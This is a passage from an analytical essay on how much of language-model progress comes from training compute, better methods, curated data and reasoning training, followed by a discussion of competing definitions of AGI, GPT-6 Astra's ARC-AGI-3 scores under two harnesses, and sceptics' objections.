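Tenfold more compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Starting from 50%, three successive tenfold increases would therefore raise a model's score to 69%, 83% and 91%. Models from the latest period scored 0.69 higher than models from the earliest period with the same compute and the same kind of developer. Dividing by 0.79 converts this into tenfold steps of compute:

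10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

So matching a late model's score with early methods would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. Oddly, the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, already had an advantage of 0.70, so by this measure shared methods stopped improving after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain was about 2.2-fold and not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Some of the 7.5-fold gain may reflect smaller developers adopting methods the leaders already knew.

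Some companies used compute much more efficiently than others. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times the compute. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and differences between companies explained about 14%. Another 47% was specific to individual models.

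These proportions change when we look only at the best model in each period. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later model's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier. These percentages depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both if we start from about 10^18 FLOP, an extremely small training run, but would give 52% and 81% if we started from 10^22 FLOP.

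Methods mattered far more below the frontier. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% needed 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the period, an Nvidia model needed only 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction. Shared progress and company techniques contributed about equally to that reduction. When small developers are included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

Some of these savings may come from incomplete accounting. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

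### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

Meta's Llama 2 70B, the early leader in the data, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the late leader, scored 84.6%. In log-odds, that is a rise of about 2.5, from −0.84 to 1.70. Mertens and colleagues divide this rise into four parts and repeat the analysis with DeepSeek V3 as the late leader.

| Part of the rise from Llama 2 70B | To GPT-4.5 | To DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
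| More compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company techniques | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total, as published | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Total, from the scores | +2.5 | +1.8 |

The first figure comes from the estimated compute, which rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, or 3.7 tenfold steps worth 0.79 each. Compute alone should therefore have produced more than the whole improvement. Adding the gains from shared and company techniques puts the prediction well above GPT-4.5's actual score, and the −1.3 is the actual score minus that prediction.

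OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute. The figure of 10^27.6 is an estimate from LifeArchitect.AI, an independent website, and Mertens and colleagues concede that such estimates are very uncertain. An estimate that is too high raises compute's contribution and lowers the individual model's by the same amount. The table shows this pattern, though GPT-4.5 may instead have used its compute poorly. If GPT-4.5 used a fiftieth as much compute as estimated, the individual model's contribution would be about zero and compute's would be 1.6, which is still more than 60% of the improvement.

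The choice of Llama 2 as the starting point matters at least as much. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, so Llama 2 led only among the models in the dataset. Compute rose about 5,000-fold in the 19 months between the dataset's two leaders, much more than it rose at the frontier. At the usual growth rate of fivefold a year, compute would have risen about 13-fold and added 0.9 to the log-odds, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress.

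Mertens and colleagues checked their result by removing every model whose compute figure came from LifeArchitect.AI. DeepSeek V3 then became the late leader, with a score of 73.2%. Compute was still the largest contributor, but the published figures for this check don't add up. The four parts sum to 1.2, the stated total is 2.5, and the total implied by the scores is 1.8. The parts would sum to 1.8 if the individual model's contribution were −0.1 instead of −0.7.

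A bigger problem is that the study seems to overstate DeepSeek V3's compute. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP seems to count all of them. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, which would reduce compute's contribution from 1.5 to roughly 0.5 if nothing else in the regression changed. Shared progress would then have contributed more than compute.

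The effect of compute also seems weaker among large models. For the 61 largest models from major developers, tenfold more compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79, while shared progress was worth about a 50-fold increase in compute. With that slope, the jump to GPT-4.5 would add 1.7 rather than 2.9. The sample is small, and errors in the compute estimates would tend to flatten the slope, but these models are the closest to the frontier.

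The study leaves out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because the data don't record how much compute a model uses while answering. When these models were included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute's share at the frontier was 75% at the start and 73% at the end, and the gain from shared methods rose to 11-fold.

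Compute was probably the largest factor in the best models' scores before reasoning models arrived. The 80–90% figure is much less certain, because it depends on an arbitrary starting point, an outsider's estimate and the choice of two models.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The regression assumes that a better method saves every developer the same proportion of compute, however much they use. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over time in what a tenfold increase in compute was worth, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, present evidence that the transformer, one of the most important methods, saves a larger proportion as compute grows.

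The researchers started from an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this reduction, they took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The separate reductions, including the one from replacing older LSTM networks with transformers, multiply to 21.7-fold. The measured reduction from all the changes together was 7.9-fold, so their effects partly overlapped.

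That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

The advantage grew because the transformer's loss fell more steeply. Suppose the loss above the irreducible level falls as C^−q for the old design and as C^−p for the new one, with p larger than q. The compute saved by switching is then proportional to

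C^(1 − q/p)

where C is what the old design would have needed. If q is two thirds of p, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving ten times larger. If p and q are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. That is roughly what the researchers found when they compared a modern transformer with one built from components of 2017. The later improvements lowered the curve without making it steeper.

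Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives these savings:

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might reduce the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the estimated 32-fold gain from a decade of better hardware.

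This makes it hard to divide the credit between compute and ideas. The transformer was a new idea in 2017, but most of its benefit came later, as companies trained larger models. Nearly all the models in Mertens and colleagues' data are transformers, so their regression attributes to compute improvements that the same compute might not have produced in an LSTM. A regression on a mix of LSTMs and transformers would have attributed more of the improvement to the transformer's design.

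The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

The exact totals are very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude in compute. The researchers acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. There is better evidence that the advantage of transformers grew over the tested range than there is for any 2023 figure.

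### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually report algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's review compiles estimates by Ho, Whitfill, Scher and others, and includes Epoch's own best guess.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
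| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct comparisons | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher (2025) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are all very wide, though they aren't all of the same kind. If methods improve threefold a year while training compute grows fivefold, compute contributes about 59% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve tenfold a year, compute contributes about 41%. So these estimates can't show whether compute or better methods mattered more.

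Direct comparisons between models give especially erratic estimates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that were a typical month's progress, methods would become 5^12, or more than 240 million, times as efficient in a year. *A Rosetta Stone* calls its own direct comparisons quite unreliable. Statistical models avoid such extreme estimates but rely on assumptions about how progress works, such as that every company has equally good methods at any given time.

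Epoch AI also finds the high estimates hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet both are transformers with broadly similar parts. Growing returns to scale could explain some of such a large gain, and better training data could explain much of the rest.

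### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that come from data. His best example is Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He describes its architecture and training set-up as practically identical to Llama 2's, but it performs far better. He attributes this mostly to larger datasets that are much closer to the tasks people care about, including large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

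In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so they compared average scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks.

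At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han report that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent, because adding a score for the data to a score for the recipe explained 88% of the variation. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlapped. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That yearly rate is also far slower than the estimates in the table above.

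Patel and Han's models were tiny by commercial standards, trained with about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. They expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also argue that newer designs are valuable mainly because they make large training runs possible, by preventing numerical breakdowns and fitting the work onto many chips. A small experiment would show hardly any of that benefit.

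Improving training data takes more than money. The Pile, a varied collection that included scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did worse in this experiment than the much smaller OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks tested ordinary English. People have to work out what models learn from different kinds of text, and modern filters often rely on a classifier trained to pick out text that improves a model's performance. This is technical progress, though it involves no new theory of how minds work.

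For the same reason, gains from data are ambiguous evidence of deeper structure. Selecting clear explanations of mathematics could help a network learn rules it would miss in a jumble of web pages, but adding thousands of exam-style questions could raise scores just by making that kind of question familiar. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody tests. If so, part of the apparent progress is a change in which things models know.

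Curation also has a limit. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only pick out its best parts once. Text written by other models or by paid experts may extend the supply. Millidge says that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such material, each have revenues of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. That is a lot of money for data, but a small fraction of what the four technology companies spend on buildings and equipment.

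### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering. They give a model problems with checkable answers, let it make many attempts at each, and change its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which researchers had studied for decades before language models existed.

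Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more training compute. But reasoning models also use much more compute each time they answer, so part of the computation shifts from training to use.

Reasoning training needed both large models and better data. If a weak model succeeds once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, and training will have nothing to reinforce. A stronger model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will succeed about 50 times in a thousand. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. Someone also has to write the problems and the programs that check the answers, and build working copies of websites where a model can practise tasks such as shopping.

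So pretraining compute made the technique useful, paid labour supplied the practice material, and researchers had to find a way to make the training work. Counting only spending on pretraining compute leaves out the labour and the research. Mertens and colleagues' regression leaves them out too, because it excludes reasoning models. Patel and Han say a large part of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

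### The price of the next improvement

The spending argument is on firmer ground about diminishing returns. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of compute, provided that developers divide the compute sensibly between parameters and text. The exponent comes from the two exponents for parameters and data:

αβ / (α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

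Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, reaching that level would take a little under three years.

The figure of 90 is uncertain. Epoch AI's revised constants for the same experiments imply about 50. Gundlach and colleagues trained their own small transformers on different text, divided into tokens differently, and measured an exponent of 0.093, which implies about 1,700.

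In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula, the total loss falls as compute to the power of about −0.05, so halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 90 times from Chinchilla's formula, which halves only the loss above a floor of 1.69 nats per token. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so the loss being halved includes the part that Chinchilla's formula treats as unavoidable.

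No amount of compute could halve the loss of a model like Chinchilla, from 1.94 to 0.97, under the later Chinchilla formula, because that formula's floor is above 0.97. From the same starting point, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the total loss by about 21% according to Kaplan's older formula, but by only about 6% according to Chinchilla's. Kaplan's formula leaves out the floor, which matters little when a model's loss is far above it, but the error grows as models improve.

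A small reduction in loss can still be worth a lot to users, and the scores in Mertens and colleagues' study rose substantially with each tenfold increase in compute. But these increases are hard to pay for. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 because of their investment in AI, and that they and Microsoft together lost $900 billion in market value the day after announcing their results. The investment is also bringing in money, with Google's cloud revenue more than doubling in a year and Amazon's growing by 39%.

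If investors forced companies to slow down, Mertens and colleagues would expect slower progress at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that compute savings from methods that work better at larger scales would also stop growing. Better data might make up some of the difference. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

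### What a gain's origin says about what a model learned

Even if we knew that compute had produced 88% of the improvement in test scores, we wouldn't know whether the larger models had memorised more chemistry or become better at reasoning about it. A regression on scores would give the same result in both cases.

Earlier experiments show that whether progress came from compute has little to do with whether a model found deeper structure. Power and colleagues' network went from memorised answers to a general solution through longer training alone, so extra compute led it to discover structure in the data.

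A network's design can affect what it learns as well as how much compute it needs. Fu and colleagues' transformer learned to separate odd numbers from even ones, but their LSTM didn't.

Results are harder to predict without a theory of intelligence, because a developer who doesn't know why a method works can't say in advance where it will stop working.

Researchers could compare what compute and curation each contribute by choosing two models that score the same on a standard exam, a large one trained on ordinary web pages and a small one trained on carefully chosen text. They would then give both models problems unlike anything in either training set.

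## Do these findings show that language models are approaching AGI?

If a model has learned rules that hold in new cases, it should be able to solve problems unlike anything in its training text, as we would expect of AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on a test made up of games that it had to work out without instructions. The foundation that runs the test doesn't call Astra AGI. People who say that AGI is close, or already here, often mean different things by the term.

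### What company leaders have claimed

Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources comes from *Three Observations*, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Altman used "resources" to mean chiefly training compute, data and the compute a model uses while answering.

We can't use the rule to predict when the gains will add up to AGI, because nobody has established where human ability falls on the scale. Charts of the rule are also easy to misread. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds ten points to a test score. Going from 50 to 80 then takes a thousand times the resources, but it looks like a short, steady climb on a logarithmic axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people got excited about OpenAI's early reasoning models because they misread charts of this kind.

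Altman expects the spending to pay off anyway, because he thinks each gain in intelligence multiplies its economic value by more than the previous gain did. For the spending to pay off, a gain that costs ten times as much must eventually be worth at least ten times as much. This is a forecast about markets, and it could be right regardless of what models have learned.

About a year later, Altman bet that "there is another new architecture to find" that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI. The quote doesn't establish that, since someone can expect a better architecture and still think that transformers would reach AGI with more compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the switch from LSTMs to transformers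 saved a larger share of compute at larger scales. Another change like that could make AGI arrive sooner without showing that transformers could never have reached it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. He expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be "jagged", meaning brilliant at some tasks and poor at some easy ones, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His percentage has no defined scale, and it may reflect how willing he was to use the term "AGI" as much as how far the technology still had to go.

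At about the same time, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. He defined AGI as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. One lucky success among many attempts would meet that standard. Huang also said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia, so AGI by his definition can fall far short of what people do.

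### Three meanings of AGI

*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. Three definitions cover most of the disagreement.

On one view, a system is an AGI if it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already met this standard, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting words takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can learn to do many other tasks.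 Musser points out that language doesn't play this role in people, since someone who loses the ability to speak through brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this economic standard by learning each occupation separately, without learning any deep rules that the occupations share.

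The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed a million examples to learn a job wouldn't meet this definition, however well it did the job.

The same evidence therefore counts differently under each definition:

| Evidence | Open-ended range of tasks | Most valuable work | Learning as efficiently as people |
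|---|---|---|---|
| One model can handle law, code and history | Enough by itself | Counts if the work is reliable | Says little, because the training text covered all three |
| Astra learns new games in few moves | Adds little | Indirect evidence | Strong evidence, within such games |
| Models solve open mathematical problems | Adds little | Direct evidence for a few occupations | Weak evidence, because models study so much mathematics first |
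| Models train on far more text than anyone reads | Doesn't matter | Matters only through cost | Counts against them |

The last row describes the main complaint of Joscha Bach, another AI researcher whom Musser interviewed. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Evolution shaped human brains, so people don't learn from scratch, but nobody knows how to compare that inheritance with trillions of tokens of text.

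The economic standard is the hardest to judge from benchmarks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that most benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, tasks depend on one another and on other people, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, according to *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

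### From shared structure to AGI

The argument that extra compute brings AGI closer by uncovering shared structure needs five premises:

1. With more compute, models find more structure in their training data.
2. Much of the added structure consists of rules that many tasks share, rather than rarer facts and patterns.
3. Models can use what they learned from text on tasks unlike any in the text.
4. AGI requires nothing that this kind of training can't supply.
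5. Developers can afford enough compute to cover the remaining distance.

Experiments that held the training text fixed support the claim that more compute lets language models find more structure. The evidence that this structure consists of rules is mixed, and whether developers can afford further gains depends on their budgets and on better methods.

The weakest premise is that what models learn from text carries over to unfamiliar tasks. A model can state a rule and still fail to identify where it applies. For example, three commercial models could all state Newton's law but didn't identify it in a table of planetary data. The strong correlations between benchmark scores don't support the premise, because the training text covered the subjects that the benchmarks test. Testing the premise requires tasks that are new to the model.

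### Learning games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this than most tests. It consists of turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do by trying them, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. Before launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

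Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps between turns. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI built for this purpose. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it acts.

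| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Retaining earlier conclusions evidently mattered more than doing more reasoning at each turn.

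It is debatable which score is fairer. A person playing these games also remembers their thoughts from a minute ago, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions people played under. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which contains all the information a player needs. That harness is also the only one that allows a like-for-like comparison between companies.

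Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, one of them, later noted that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning and condense its context. Three times 7.8% is about 23%, so most of the gap to 99.9% probably came from changes in the model rather than from memory, although the two tests may have used different games.

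Astra also learned quickly. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who gave up, which makes the comparison slightly harder for Astra. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even after models could finish the games.

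People are still far cheaper. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332, enough to pay for more than 1,300 human attempts at that rate. Anyone who defines AGI as requiring human efficiency has to specify whether they mean efficiency in moves, money, energy or training data.

Astra's notes are the best evidence that it was working with rules. In one game it recorded the length of each moving part, where the controls were and what each one did. It then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", in a shorthand it had made up for that game. In a separate set-up called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, it built a program to find its way through a maze, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting where patrols would move. Another program compared its predictions with what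 happened. Human players had no such tools, so the PRO-LONG runs can't be compared with human play, but they do show a model writing down the rules of an unfamiliar game and checking them.

Vafa and colleagues' orbit network never did anything like this. Astra is vastly larger, but it also had an advantage unrelated to size, because it could press a button and see what changed. The orbit network only received recorded positions, which an ellipse explained perfectly well.

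The premise that models can handle unfamiliar tasks is much better supported than it was a year ago, at least for tasks of this type. In a comment on the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it held to that position after the result. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

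The result also doesn't show that Astra's ability came from text. Some of the games are public, so a developer could write thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The training wouldn't reveal the answers to the hidden games, but it would teach the model to look for controls, counters and goals. Outsiders can't tell how much of this training Astra had.

### Open problems in mathematics

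A model can't have memorised the answer to an open mathematical problem, because nobody has published one. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving several such problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks of points joined by lines. According to the conjecture, if a network stays connected no matter which single line is removed, some collection of closed loops together runs along every line exactly twice.

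Stronger models produced further results. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year before it upgraded to a new one. Answers to long-standing questions then began arriving one after another in a single thread on its internal Slack, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat their training text. A proof that connects known ideas in a new way uses structure that goes beyond any one passage of that text. But the tasks are more familiar to the models than the games are. The training text includes a great deal of mathematics, and developers can train models intensively on it because a computer can often check the answers. Proving a conjecture about networks shows that a model can go further in a field it was trained on, but the model may be no better at unrelated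 work, such as running a school.

Much of the evidence also comes from the company that made the models. To judge how reliable the models are, we would need to know how many problems OpenAI tried, how many attempts each one took and how much its mathematicians helped. Solving ten problems out of twenty would show much greater reliability than solving ten out of ten thousand.

Solving an already stated problem is also different from inventing the concepts that make a new field possible. One OpenAI paper from late 2026 may have come closer to inventing such concepts. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that critics dispute what the paper should have cited, which puts the originality of its theory in doubt.

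### Pretraining, post-training and tools

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released figures that offer a little evidence about where such abilities come from. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as the main measure of progress. He argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict its data. The company measured its models' loss before post-training, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

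| Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent number of equally likely choices | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematical problems |

The correspondence supports the idea that small reductions in loss can bring large new abilities, but Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the scale. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection still applies, because a forecast of unspecified new abilities is almost impossible to refute.

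METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but would take just under one at the new rate.

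*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Because GPT-5.2 was a much more capable product, it concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If that is right, a model can get much better at difficult tasks while barely improving at predicting code.

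The flat stretch may partly result from how loss is measured, though. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser cut a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 had an average loss of 0.91 nats per token, or 910 nats for the whole file. If the new tokeniser cut the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 1.01 per token. A model whose total loss was 10% lower would have a loss of 0.91 per token, the same as GPT-4, and would appear not to have improved. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that measurement also explains the shape of the curve. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the sample of code was small.

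Even with perfect measurements, the figures wouldn't isolate the effect of compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. He also mentions that developers can change how much code goes into the training data. Adding code should lower the loss on code without necessarily improving the model in other areas. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the research.

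Raschka divides the work into three stages. Pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task. ARC Prize ran the same model in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, so we can measure the harness's contribution there, but not that of the other two stages. Pretraining may have given Astra the idea of a maze or a counter, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to test its guesses before relying on them.

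OpenAI could separate those contributions by giving GPT-4's pretrained network Astra's post-training and harness, then testing both models on new games. If the older network did nearly as well, most of the improvement would be due to post-training. If it failed completely, something in the newer pretraining would be essential, though that could be better data rather than more compute. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't have the pretrained networks or the training recipes.

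A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model either. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, as the company's model for people's hardest projects. Its pretraining loss was far below GPT-5.2's, but thezvi found that it had become more intelligent but worse in many practical respects. That is one user's impression, but it illustrates that a model needs more than good predictions to meet a definition of AGI based on useful work.

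### What the sceptics say is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, called JEPA. While a language model predicts the next token, JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts only the summary, so it can ignore irrelevant details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun would add a second system that learns from the consequences of its actions. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had never seen before.

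Astra's success weakens the claim that language models can't form a working model of an unfamiliar world, since Astra wrote down the rules of new games and used them to plan. It doesn't refute LeCun, because grid games have few possible positions, no friction, and rules that are easy to put into symbols, so they should be the easiest kind of world for a system trained on text and code. Astra is also more than a scaled-up text predictor, since its post-training and harness contributed to its success. Even if LeCun is right that scaling alone won't produce AGI, developers could still reach it by adding other kinds of training to a language model.

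Ilya Sutskever, whose murder-mystery example supports the idea that prediction requires understanding, now also doubts that more scale is enough. In a November 2025 interview, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He also argued that models generalise much worse than people do. His doubts are compatible with the example, which was about what a very good predictor would have to know.

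OpenAI's loss has fallen since early 2026, which shows that pretraining could still bring gains, but the company credits research as well as compute, which is close to what Sutskever expected. On generalisation, Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people, but it had been trained on far more text than any of them had read, so the result doesn't show that it would learn as well as a person from the same experience.

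This distinction is central to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who created the ARC tests. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has practised. ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of this efficiency, the number of actions needed in a new game, and Astra needed fewer than typical players. Chollet's full definition also accounts for everything Astra learned beforehand, which nobody outside OpenAI can list.

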